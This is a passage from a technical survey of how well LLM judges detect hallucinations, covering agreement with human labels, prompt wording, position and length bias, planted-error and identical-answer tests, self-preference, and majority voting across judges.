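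The simplest remedy is to write better instructions. A developer can add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Alternatively, raters can select every label that fits, though this may take more effort and cost more. Guerdan and colleagues found that when forced-choice labels already exist, collecting both forced-choice and select-all labels for about 100 items recovered most of the benefit.

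Indeterminacy also affects the hallucination rate a developer reports. Suppose 30 of 1,000 summaries clearly contain a hallucination and another 60 could reasonably be labeled either way. The rate is then anywhere from 3% to 9%, depending on how the developer treats the 60. More labels would narrow the confidence interval around whichever rate the labeling instructions produce, but they wouldn't show which rate is right.

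Copyright judgements are probably more prone to this problem, since even courts apply the tests for substantial similarity inconsistently. The formulas work for any yes-or-no verdict, so a developer could apply them to an LLM copyright judge. But the result would estimate how often the chosen raters see too much similarity, not how often a court would find infringement.

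## Comparing hallucination judges with human labels

Every correction for a judge's errors depends on human labels. Researchers also use such labels to test judges directly, by having people and a judge grade the same outputs and measuring how often their verdicts match. This rate estimates how often the judge would agree with those people on similar outputs.

It can't show that the people were measuring the right thing, because a judge can agree closely with annotators who apply the wrong rule.

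Published kappas range from about 0 to above 0.8. Some of that variation comes from the judge model, and some from the prompt wording, the test outputs and the annotators.

### Changing the criterion in the prompt

Valjakka and colleagues changed the criterion while keeping the answers and human labels fixed. They took 300 questions from three public collections: ordinary trivia (TriviaQA), questions that require combining facts (HotpotQA), and questions that invite popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Three small open models answered every question, producing 900 answers. One annotator labelled the answers for factual correctness and found hallucinations in 401.

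Seven judge models then graded the 900 answers with two main prompts. One contained the faithfulness rule and an instruction not to use outside knowledge. The other contained the factual-correctness rule, which allows correct details that are not in the reference.

Each range in the table covers the three models that wrote the answers, and each arrow runs from the faithfulness prompt to the factual-correctness prompt.

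| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | Kappa, factual-correctness prompt | False positives (of 499 acceptable answers) | False negatives (of 401 hallucinated answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 0.63–0.77 | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39–0.59 | 0.60–0.69 | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 |
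| Gemma 2 9B | 0.38–0.57 | 0.50–0.62 | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.21–0.38 | 0.43–0.61 | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23–0.37 | 0.22–0.47 | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of Mistral 7B's 300 answers, including 144 of the 147 that the annotator accepted. The prompt's instructions didn't match the labels. GPT-5.4 was mostly following those instructions, because a reference answer of a few words almost never fully supports a complete sentence.

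Claude Opus 4.7 changed little because, even under the stricter prompt, it already accepted most of the answers the annotator accepted. The experiments don't explain why it accepted them. A developer who wants faithfulness might prefer GPT-5.4's more literal reading, but the study has no human faithfulness labels to test that.

The best kappas, 0.76 to 0.78, are close to the 0.81 that the two human annotators reached on a third of the answers. The factual-correctness prompt closely follows the annotators' guide, which helps agreement. The gain shows how much it matters to give the judge and the annotators the same rule, but it doesn't show which rule is better.

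The factual-correctness prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which might have helped by itself. To find out, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short and a structured version of each rule and ran all four prompts on GPT-5-mini. These are its kappas across all 900 answers:

| | Short prompt | Prompt with decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Factual correctness | 0.71 | 0.74 |

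The rule made a large difference. The decision tree made almost no difference under factual correctness and reduced agreement under faithfulness. A third main prompt, which added rules for unusual cases, did not consistently improve agreement.

All seven judges missed more hallucinations with the factual-correctness prompt. For GPT-5.4, 43 more misses is a reasonable price for 305 fewer false alarms. Llama 3 8B missed 260 of the 401 hallucinations, and its errors fell so unevenly that it would have ranked the three models in exactly the wrong order:

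| Model that wrote the answers | Hallucination rate, human labels | Hallucination rate, Llama 3 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.0% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.0% | 12.7% |

A quick check did not expose this problem. The researchers had tried the prompt on six simple cases, such as a correct answer with a true extra detail, and every judge, including Llama 3 8B, got all six right.

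### Deleting the elaborations

To test whether true elaborations caused the false positives, Valjakka and colleagues took 140 answers that both annotators had accepted. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, deleted everything except the part that answered the question, without adding or changing any words. Human auditors rejected two of the shortened answers. The other 138 averaged 16 words, down from 48.

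GPT-5-mini then graded both versions with the faithfulness prompt. It flagged 73 of the full answers (53%) but only 32 of the shortened ones (23%). For example, it flagged a full answer that said the River Yarra flows through Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria, but did not flag the shortened version. The reference answer was just "Melbourne".

Elaboration therefore accounts for more than half of these false positives, but 28 of the answers were still flagged after the cuts. Besides factual details, the deleted text included advice, hedging, and a model's remarks about being an AI, which a short reference answer wouldn't support either.

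### Replacing the judge with word overlap

Some researchers don't use a judge and instead label answers by counting the words they share with a reference answer. Valjakka and colleagues list several papers that treat an answer as correct only if its ROUGE-L score, the overlap measure described earlier, reaches a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5. The full answer about the Yarra has 19 words and shares one with its one-word reference. Its score is 2 × 1 / (19 + 1) = 0.10, so it would count as a hallucination at either threshold.

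Tuning the threshold to the human labels gave best values between 0.03 and 0.07, but ROUGE-L's kappa was still only 0.35 to 0.47. At such low thresholds, most of its errors were missed hallucinations, because a wrong answer can easily share a word or two with the right one.

An entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, made the opposite mistake. It applied the faithfulness rule so strictly that it flagged 468 of the 499 acceptable answers at the standard threshold, where its kappa was between 0.03 and 0.05. Its kappa rose to between 0.22 and 0.40 at a threshold of 0.01, the most lenient tested.

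Poor labels can also mislead people who develop other ways to detect hallucinations. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) examined detectors that work without a reference answer. One uses perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to its own words. Another uses semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question repeatedly.

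The study measured each detector's AUROC twice, once against labels from ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and once against labels from GPT-4o-mini, a judge model. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. NQ-Open, in the table, is a set of real Google searches.

| Detector | Answers | AUROC, ROUGE labels | AUROC, judge labels |
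|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Mistral 7B on NQ-Open | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | Mistral 7B on NQ-Open | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.83 |

On Mistral's answers, perplexity looked like a good detector under the ROUGE labels but only slightly better than guessing under the judge's. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original ROUGE-based score, the drop is 31%. On Llama's trivia answers, however, both detectors looked better under the judge's labels.

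Answer length probably explains much of why detectors look better than they are when scored with ROUGE. ROUGE labels many long correct answers as hallucinations, so a detector that reacts to length scores well for flagging them. Janiak and colleagues found that simple statistics on answer length could match or beat some of the sophisticated detectors. The gap between the two sets of labels also tended to narrow when they showed the models examples of the expected format.

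Three people then graded 200 of Mistral's answers to check the labels. GPT-4o-mini's flags had 74% precision, 96% recall and a kappa of 0.72. ROUGE had the same recall, but its precision was 40% and its kappa 0.14. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so neither set of figures measures performance on a typical sample.

The judge is clearly the better source of labels here. But the revised detector scores are also approximate, because about a quarter of the judge's flags in this sample were wrong and the study counts refusals as hallucinations.

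ROUGE mostly raised false alarms in this study and mostly missed hallucinations in Valjakka and colleagues' study, probably because the two studies used different thresholds. Neither threshold made ROUGE a good substitute for reading the answer.

### Accuracy when most answers are acceptable

If most answers in a test set are acceptable, a judge can score well while missing nearly all the bad ones. This happened in the validation of FACTS Grounding, Google's benchmark for answers based on a document. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts with each of their three judge models and compared the verdicts with human labels.

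In the paper, a grounded answer counts as "positive", so the false-positive rate is the share of ungrounded answers that the judge passed. The reported rates imply 344 grounded and 62 ungrounded answers, or 406 in all, but the paper states 402. The table converts the rates to counts. It also includes the judges for version 2 of the benchmark, which Cheng and colleagues chose using 320 other answers.

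| Judge | Accuracy | Ungrounded answers caught | Grounded answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 1 test set** | | | |
| Never flags anything | 84.7% | 0 of 62 | 0 of 344 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SimpleQA-style prompt | 85.2% | 7 of 62 | 5 of 344 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chosen prompt | 83.5% | 34 of 62 | 39 of 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, chosen prompt | 87.0% | 27 of 62 | 18 of 344 |
| GPT-4o, chosen prompt | 80.5% | 42 of 62 | 59 of 344 |
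| **Version 2 test set** | | | |
| Never flags anything | 78.8% | 0 of 68 | 0 of 252 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, chosen prompt | 75.9% | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 |
| GPT-5, chosen prompt | 71.6% | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 |

With the SimpleQA-style prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the human labels on 85% of answers but failed to flag 89% of the ungrounded ones. It got only two more answers right than a judge that never flags anything. The prompt the researchers chose for Claude lowered accuracy by almost two percentage points but caught 34 ungrounded answers instead of 7.

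The researchers chose prompts by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores (precision and recall combined) for grounded and ungrounded answers, so the rarer kind counts as much as the common one. Claude's macro-F1 was 55% with the SimpleQA-style prompt and 70% with the chosen one. These scores are probably slightly too high, because the researchers selected the best of seven prompts on the same answers they used to report the results.

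Both version 2 judges have lower accuracy than a judge that never flags anything. They are still far more useful, because one catches about half of the ungrounded answers and the other about two thirds. But more than half of their flags are wrong (precision is 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 40% for GPT-5), so using either judge to block these answers would withhold more good answers than bad ones.

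These errors also affect the benchmark's scores. On the 320 test answers, averaging the two judges' results would give a grounded share of 70%, compared with 79% from human labels. A leaderboard score could therefore be several points too low, and the error might differ between models.

With the version 1 prompt, GPT-5 caught only 19 of the 68 ungrounded answers and wrongly flagged 18 grounded ones. With the version 2 prompt, it caught more than twice as many ungrounded answers but wrongly flagged nearly four times as many grounded ones.

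Cheng and colleagues tested two of the judge's verdicts separately on the benchmark's questions about images. When the judge flagged a contradiction, it was right 63% of the time, and it caught 78% of the contradictions that people had marked. When it flagged missing essential facts, it was right 65% of the time, and it caught 83% of the cases that people had marked. This second check also failed 36% of the answers that people considered complete enough.

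### Showing the judge labelled examples

Tamber and colleagues improved a judge by giving it labelled examples, without changing the model. They used the annotated summaries in FaithBench and measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. The best method without labelled examples used o3-mini and reached 68.8%. For each summary being judged, FaithJudge gave the same model the other nine summaries of the article with the annotators' marks, and reached 84.0%.

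Examples didn't help every model. Llama 3.1 8B scored about 61% with them, no better than it had with the FACTS Grounding prompt alone. Combining the verdicts of several larger models didn't beat o3-mini.

| Annotators' label | Summaries | Flagged by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted hallucination | 396 | 322 (81%) |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 (57%) |
| Benign addition | 84 | 34 (40%) |
| Consistent with the article | 203 | 27 (13%) |

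The 84.0% figure covers only the first and last rows. It would fall to about 78% if questionable summaries counted as problems and benign ones as acceptable. The questionable and benign summaries total 151, a fifth of the collection, and a judge in a real product couldn't skip them.

FaithBench is also unusually difficult because its creators chose articles on which existing detectors disagreed. With the FACTS Grounding prompt, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 82.6% on RAGTruth, another collection of summaries, but only 65.9% on FaithBench, so a developer's impression of the judge would depend on which result they saw.

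Two thirds of the summaries in the first and last rows contain unwanted hallucinations, so FaithJudge's precision on them is 92%. If only 5% of summaries contained them and the error rates stayed the same, precision would drop to 24%.

The examples come from the same annotation project as the labels used to test the judge. Besides facts about the article, the judge may therefore learn how strict those annotators were, for instance about loose paraphrases. This is an advantage only if the developer wants the same standards.

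### Choosing the annotators

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compares one judge with two groups of people who rated the same summaries. The ratings come from SummEval, in which 16 systems each summarised 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated all 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Consistency (whether the summary's facts match the article) is the closest of the four to hallucination.

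The judge, Qwen2.5 32B, had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear relationship, and 0 is none.) The contrast was greatest for consistency:

| Consistency ratings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 0.61 |
| Judge and crowdworkers | 0.03 |
| Experts and crowdworkers | 0.01 |
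| One expert and the other experts | 0.93 |
| One crowdworker and the other crowdworkers | 0.63 |

The crowdworkers agreed with each other fairly well, which suggests they weren't simply careless. Their ratings varied partly with the article being summarized, but they varied with the system that wrote the summary no more than chance would predict. The system explained about a third of the variation in the experts' consistency ratings. The crowdworkers' ratings are therefore little help in finding which system writes the most faithful summaries.

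Narayanan tested six Qwen2.5 models as judges, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest, but the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded about 0.05.

The reason the groups differed is unknown. The experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's first-round scores in the second, while the crowdworkers rated in a single anonymous round. Some of the experts' agreement may therefore come from the procedure. The result covers one dataset and one family of judges, and it doesn't establish that the experts were right.

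It's also hard to tell how common the problem is. Of the 13 datasets Narayanan examined, only SummEval allowed this comparison summary by summary. Several others had no second group of raters or published only merged labels.

Statistical corrections can't solve this problem. A developer who calibrated the judge on the crowdworkers' ratings would estimate the crowdworkers' opinions well but learn little about the experts'.

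### Tasks on which judges and people agree

Agreement can be much higher when human experts and judge models both compare an answer with a reference. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judge models on 1,994 answers to questions on subjects including general knowledge, technical support and company documents. Three experts graded each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a reference answer. The judges did the same, using two prompts that presented the two answers in different orders.

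Pairs of experts had an average kappa of 0.80. The best judge, Mixtral 8x22B, reached 0.81. Size mattered little among the better judges. Mistral NeMo, with 12 billion parameters, reached 0.77, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.

Han and colleagues first excluded 18 judges whose scores correlated below 0.80 with the experts' average. They then checked kappa, because a judge that always scores 0.3 points too low can still have an excellent correlation. Finally, they compared each judge's kappa with the spread among the experts, and classified 23 judges as "human-like" and four as "super-consistent". Three experts form only three pairs, so that spread is a rough benchmark, and the kappas themselves are more informative.

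Several features made this task easier. The judge and the experts both had a correct reference answer, so neither had to search for evidence, and they had only three grades to choose from. The experts also had to reach 80% accuracy in a 350-task pilot and attended weekly sessions while they worked, which probably taught them to treat borderline answers alike.

Checking an answer against a reference is a narrower task than finding hallucinations. As with SimpleQA, an answer can match the reference and get full marks even if it also includes a made-up detail. The judge and the experts can therefore agree perfectly and all miss the made-up detail.

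Judges and human annotators disagree more often on longer answers, because each additional claim is another chance to disagree. With the factual-correctness prompt, the three best judges in Valjakka and colleagues' study disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers up to 32 tokens long, and on 18–19% of complete answers of at least 96 tokens.

Another 258 answers stopped mid-text because the models had reached a length limit. The judges had more trouble with these than the second human annotator did:

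| Kappa with the main annotator | Complete answers | Cut-off answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three best judges | 0.79–0.81 | 0.53–0.58 |
| Second human annotator | 0.83 | 0.75 |

On complete answers, the best judges agreed with the main annotator almost as closely as another person did, but a single kappa for all 900 answers doesn't show this.

FACTS Grounding combines long answers with long documents. The counts for its version 2 judges give kappas against human labels of just 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.32 for GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues don't report how well people agreed with each other on those answers, so it's unclear how much a better judge could raise these kappas.

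People also find some questions harder to grade than others. In Valjakka and colleagues' study, the two annotators had a kappa of 0.83 on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts, but only 0.69 on TruthfulQA, whose questions are about misconceptions. These are rough figures from about 100 answers each. With the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5-mini's kappas were 0.56 to 0.82 on HotpotQA and 0.48 to 0.66 on TruthfulQA. A judge with a kappa of 0.65 would therefore be close to human agreement on TruthfulQA but well below it on HotpotQA.

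## Controlled tests of consistency and bias

Comparisons with human labels are only as good as the labels. A controlled test avoids much of this problem, because the researchers make a change themselves and know in advance how the verdict should respond. These examples use summaries of *The Harbour Ledger*, the invented novel:

| Change | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Swap the order of two summaries | The same summary wins |
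| Reword a summary but keep its facts | The verdict stays the same |
| Pad a summary with repetition | The score does not rise |
| Run the same prompt again | The verdict stays the same |
| Change "brother" to "sister" in a summary | The judge flags the new claim |
| Compare a summary with an exact copy of itself | The judge calls a tie |

A judge that approves every summary would pass the second, third and fourth tests, so consistency is useful only in a judge that also catches errors.

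### Order, length and repetition

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested for it by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showing a judge the two answers in both orders. GPT-4's verdicts were consistent 65% of the time, GPT-3.5's 46% and Claude v1's 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The test was hard because the two answers were often about equally good.

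One test of length bias used 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 reworded each list, and the new version was placed before the original, making the answer longer without adding information. As judges, Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded answer above the original in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran similar checks on 21 newer judges and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used three benchmarks that ask a judge to choose between two answers. MT-Bench has experts' preferences between chatbot answers, JudgeBench has answers that are objectively right or wrong, and RewardBench pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one.

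The test for position bias showed judges each MT-Bench pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The table compares some of the judges. Repeat-run reliability measures how well a judge agrees with itself on identical prompts, corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Repeat-run reliability (MT-Bench) | Position bias (MT-Bench) | Verdicts changed by swapping, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, JudgeBench |
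|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the most stable judges on repetition, but they also had the most position bias. A developer who only reran the same prompts would have rated them highly. MiniMax M2.7 was the least stable judge in the table. Swapping the answers changed 18.1% of its verdicts, but its average position bias was small because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. Some of those changes were probably random, given its instability on repetition.

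The last two columns are easier to interpret than the bias score. If a judge never calls a tie, its bias score can't be more than half the share of verdicts that change, but Qwen's score is slightly higher than the full share. Ties may have affected the calculation, because a judge that often calls ties picks the first answer less than half the time even if it has no bias.

Zheng and colleagues' remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice. This doubles the number of judgments. Putting the answers in random order requires only one judgment per comparison and works well for a win rate over thousands of comparisons, but any single verdict may still depend on the order.

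Length bias looks much smaller in the newer judges. Norman and colleagues measured it as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, and no judge exceeded 0.0103. But this measure doesn't hold quality constant, so a preference for padding could go unnoticed if the longer answers were worse in other ways. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) added harmless filler to answers in LLMBar, a benchmark designed to mislead judges. Their measure of length bias fell from 0.547 for the small Qwen3 1.7B to about 0.13 for the MiniMax models, which is still enough to matter when two models are close.

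Consistency across repeated runs is usually the easiest test for a judge to pass. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) ran each combination of 12 models and three prompts five times on 534 items, at temperature 0, which minimises randomness. Agreement between runs never fell below 95.54%. Small models such as Gemma 2 9B were more consistent than GPT-4o but less accurate. Most of the items concern harmful or sensitive content, but 68 involve checking whether an answer is factually correct according to a reference.

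These results apply only indirectly to hallucination. Most hallucination judges grade one answer at a time rather than choosing between two, and the better of two answers may still contain an invented fact. Norman and colleagues also suppressed the models' built-in reasoning, which might have changed the results. None of their three benchmarks tests copyright judgements.

### Rankings, ties and kappa

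A judge's rank on one benchmark did not reliably predict its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places (the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14). MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on all three benchmarks. Judges' kappas range only from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, so a tiny difference on MT-Bench can move a judge several places.

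Norman and colleagues also report that raw agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because MT-Bench has three labels (first answer, second answer, tie). But chance agreement can't explain a gap this large:

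| Assumed chance agreement | Kappa at 84.9% agreement |
|---|---|
| 1/3 (three balanced labels) | (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77 |
| 1/2 (two balanced labels) | (0.849 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70 |

Correcting for chance would lower the figure by 8 or 15 points, not 34. A kappa of 0.511 would require chance agreement of about 69%, which would happen only if the labels were very unbalanced.

The more likely explanation is that the raw agreement figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. Suppose people call 20 of 100 comparisons ties and split the other 80 evenly between the first and second answers, and a judge that never calls a tie matches them on 68 of those 80. Without the ties, raw agreement is 85% and kappa is 0.70. Including the ties lowers agreement to 68% and chance agreement to 40%, so kappa falls to (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 −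 0.40), or 0.47.

RewardBench, whose labels have no ties, supports this explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 95.6% of the labels. For two balanced labels, that should give a kappa of about 0.91, close to the reported 0.90.

Reporting kappa is still good practice, but it should be calculated on the same items as the agreement rate. The 34-to-41-point gap mostly reflects how these judges handle ties, so it is weak evidence about a hallucination judge that answers yes or no.

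### Planted errors

Planting errors in answers tests a hallucination judge more directly. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) introduced FBI, an early benchmark of this kind. GPT-4 Turbo answered 500 prompts, then produced altered versions of its answers. People reviewed the planted errors and discarded those that didn't work. Of the 2,400 altered answers, 1,884 should score lower than the originals, and 516 should score the same because the changes don't affect quality.

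The factual part has 483 altered answers. Some replace a name, change a number (1987 becomes 1887), reverse a statement or add a false detail. Another 69 remove an important fact, which makes an answer worse but isn't a hallucination.

Across all types of error, the five judge models missed the drop in quality in more than half of cases on average, though they did better with a reference answer. Those models are now old, so the miss rate is mainly of historical interest. But it is still worth checking that a judge's score matches its explanation, because some judges described the planted error correctly and then didn't lower the score. A developer who read only the explanations would have thought these judges worked.

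In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) present free software that generates such tests for any judge. They tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table shows the four judges' average accuracy on two benchmarks of dangerous or harmful content.

| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the answer so that the correct verdict reverses | 50% | 63% |
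| Paraphrase the answer | 58% | 72% |
| Change only spacing or indentation (three tests) | 73–83% | 50–62% |
| Make the answer longer | 65% | 77% |
| Repeat the identical input | 83% | 68% |

The first row is the planted-error test, on which a judge that flipped a coin would also average 50%. The figures are very rough because Dev and colleagues used only ten original examples from each of these benchmarks. They also scored verdicts against an expected label, not against the judge's own verdict on the original, so a low score after a change in spacing may mean that the judge was already wrong before the change. They conclude that layout changes generally cause more trouble than paraphrases, though the results on FORTRESS show the reverse. The experiment is more useful as a demonstration of the software than as a comparison of judges.

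The same study also tested judges on 16 records of AI agents at work that contained planted rule violations. Three judges each caught 14, and Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet for this test, caught 11. Two of the 16 records fell into a copyright category, but the judges had to decide whether the agent had gone along with a harmful request, not whether a text resembled a protected work.

Planting an error in an answer can leave clues, such as an awkward sentence. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) avoids this by changing the source instead. A model picks a fact the answer depends on, rewrites every passage that mentions or implies it, and removes details that would give away the original. For *The Harbour Ledger*, it might change the publisher's description so that Ines protects a sister. The answer still mentions a brother, so a judge that approved it before should now flag it. A judge that approves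 it both times either missed the conflict or relied on something other than the source.

Detecting an error is easier than judging how serious it is. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) plants errors of varying severity and checks whether the judges' scores drop as the errors get worse. A judge that gives the same low score to one wrong date and to a wholly invented biography may be useful for detecting errors, but it can't show that a new version of a model makes less serious ones.

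Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones models make naturally. In *C2-Faith* (2026), a model replaced one step in the middle of a correct chain of reasoning with a plausible but illogical one. All three judges caught 79.8% of these changes, and at least one judge missed each of the others. These results apply only to broken logic in that benchmark, so a developer who wants to correct a hallucination rate still needs to know the judge's recall on real hallucinations.

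### Identical answers

When two answers are identical, a judge that prefers one is making a mistake. Zheng and colleagues found that their judges always called a tie between identical answers. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) turned this check into a formal null test, in which there is nothing to detect. "Dark current" is their term, borrowed from the small signal that light sensors produce even in the dark.

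One test used 102 questions from RewardBench 2, covering factuality, mathematics, safety and three other subjects. Two judges first compared each question's preferred answer with an exact copy of itself, then with a rejected answer of similar length. Each judge used a neutral prompt and a strict prompt that made it more cautious about choosing a winner.

| Judge and prompt | False preferences between copies | Picked the preferred answer |
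|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 59% |
| Qwen3.6 35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87% |
| Qwen3.6 35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79% |

All four combinations passed the null test, but the strict prompt made Qwen2.5 much less useful. Over 204 comparisons between different answers, it raised the model's ties from 1 to 67 and cut its wrong choices from 35 to 16. A judge that always called a tie would also pass the null test, but it would be useless. Whether the strict prompt is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong choice is than a tie.

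The tests can also disagree in the other direction. Usami and colleagues later ran the same questions on gpt-oss-120b with the neutral prompt. The model picked the preferred answer 89% of the time but had 2 false preferences among 102 pairs of copies (2%). With so few pairs, the true rate could be as high as 6%, above the 5% limit they set in advance. Even 0 of 102 shows only that the rate is below about 3%, at the same level of confidence.

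Averages also hid failures on particular kinds of input. In an earlier test, Llama 3.1 8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts, but it chose a winner in all 80 comparisons where both answers were empty or contained only spaces. The combined error rate was 67%, but all the errors came from blank answers. In a larger test on 485 questions, another judge passed both checks overall, but with the strict prompt it picked the preferred answer only 38% of the time on questions about following precise instructions.

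Software can cause failures too. One model wrapped 211 of its 612 replies in formatting marks that the required format did not allow. Usami and colleagues excluded all its results because their limit for unreadable replies was 1%.

In a separate study, Usami and colleagues compared pairs of short computer programs that were written differently but gave the same result for every permitted input. Three judges called a tie on all 96 pairs, in both orders and with both prompts. This is a harder null test than comparing exact copies, but it requires proof that the two answers are equivalent. Such proof is rarely possible for ordinary prose, so they left out a similar test on prose.

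A developer can similarly test a hallucination judge by submitting sentences copied from the source document, which the judge should never flag as unfaithful. A copyright judge should give its highest similarity score when comparing a passage with itself.

### Self-preference and changing the judge

Self-preference is hard to separate from quality, because a model that gives its own answers high scores may write good ones. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and that the difference was 25% for Claude v1, but that GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They considered the evidence too limited to establish a bias.

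There is some direct evidence that hallucination judges favor their own outputs. FACTS Grounding (Jacovi et al.) found that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. The published scores allow a rough check, because Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each graded answers from all three. Subtracting each judge's average score for the other two models from its score for its own, then averaging the three results, gives a gap of about 2 points. Differences in the models' quality cancel out because every model counts equally on both sides of the subtraction.

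The effect also varied. On the public half of the benchmark, before evasive answers were removed, Claude ranked its own model first of nine, while the other two judges ranked it fourth. On the private half, all three judges ranked it fourth. Self-preference in this benchmark is therefore worth guarding against, but it is too small and uneven to correct by subtracting a fixed amount.

The choice of judge mattered far more. On the public half, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 70.8% with Gemini as the judge and 50.2% with GPT-4o. A developer who changed judges between two versions of a product could easily mistake a difference like this for a change in the product. Regrading the old answers with the new judge would prevent this mistake.

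A newer or larger judge isn't always more accurate. Yang and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax models on four datasets. After correction for multiple comparisons, only one size increase, from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B, brought a clear gain, on two of the datasets, and no MiniMax update did. One dataset is a sample from Han and colleagues' *Judge's Verdict*, whose task is closer to hallucination checking than choosing between two answers is. The largest Qwen3 model matched 53.0% of the human labels in that sample and the smallest matched 59.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

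More accurate judges tended to have less position bias. On LLMBar, swapping the order of the answers changed 32.0% of verdicts for Qwen3 1.7B, compared with 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax models. M2.7, the newest MiniMax model, had the 14.7% rate.

### Juries of judges

If one judge makes mistakes, a developer might ask several and take the majority verdict. This works well only when the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each err on 10% of answers:

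| How the errors overlap | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| Each judge errs independently | 2.8% |
| Half of each judge's errors are on answers that fool all three | 5.8% |
| All three err on the same answers | 10% |

In the middle row, adding judges cannot bring the error rate below 5%, because every judge is wrong about the same 5% of answers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap for nine models from seven companies. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, which is close to what a faithfulness judge does. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

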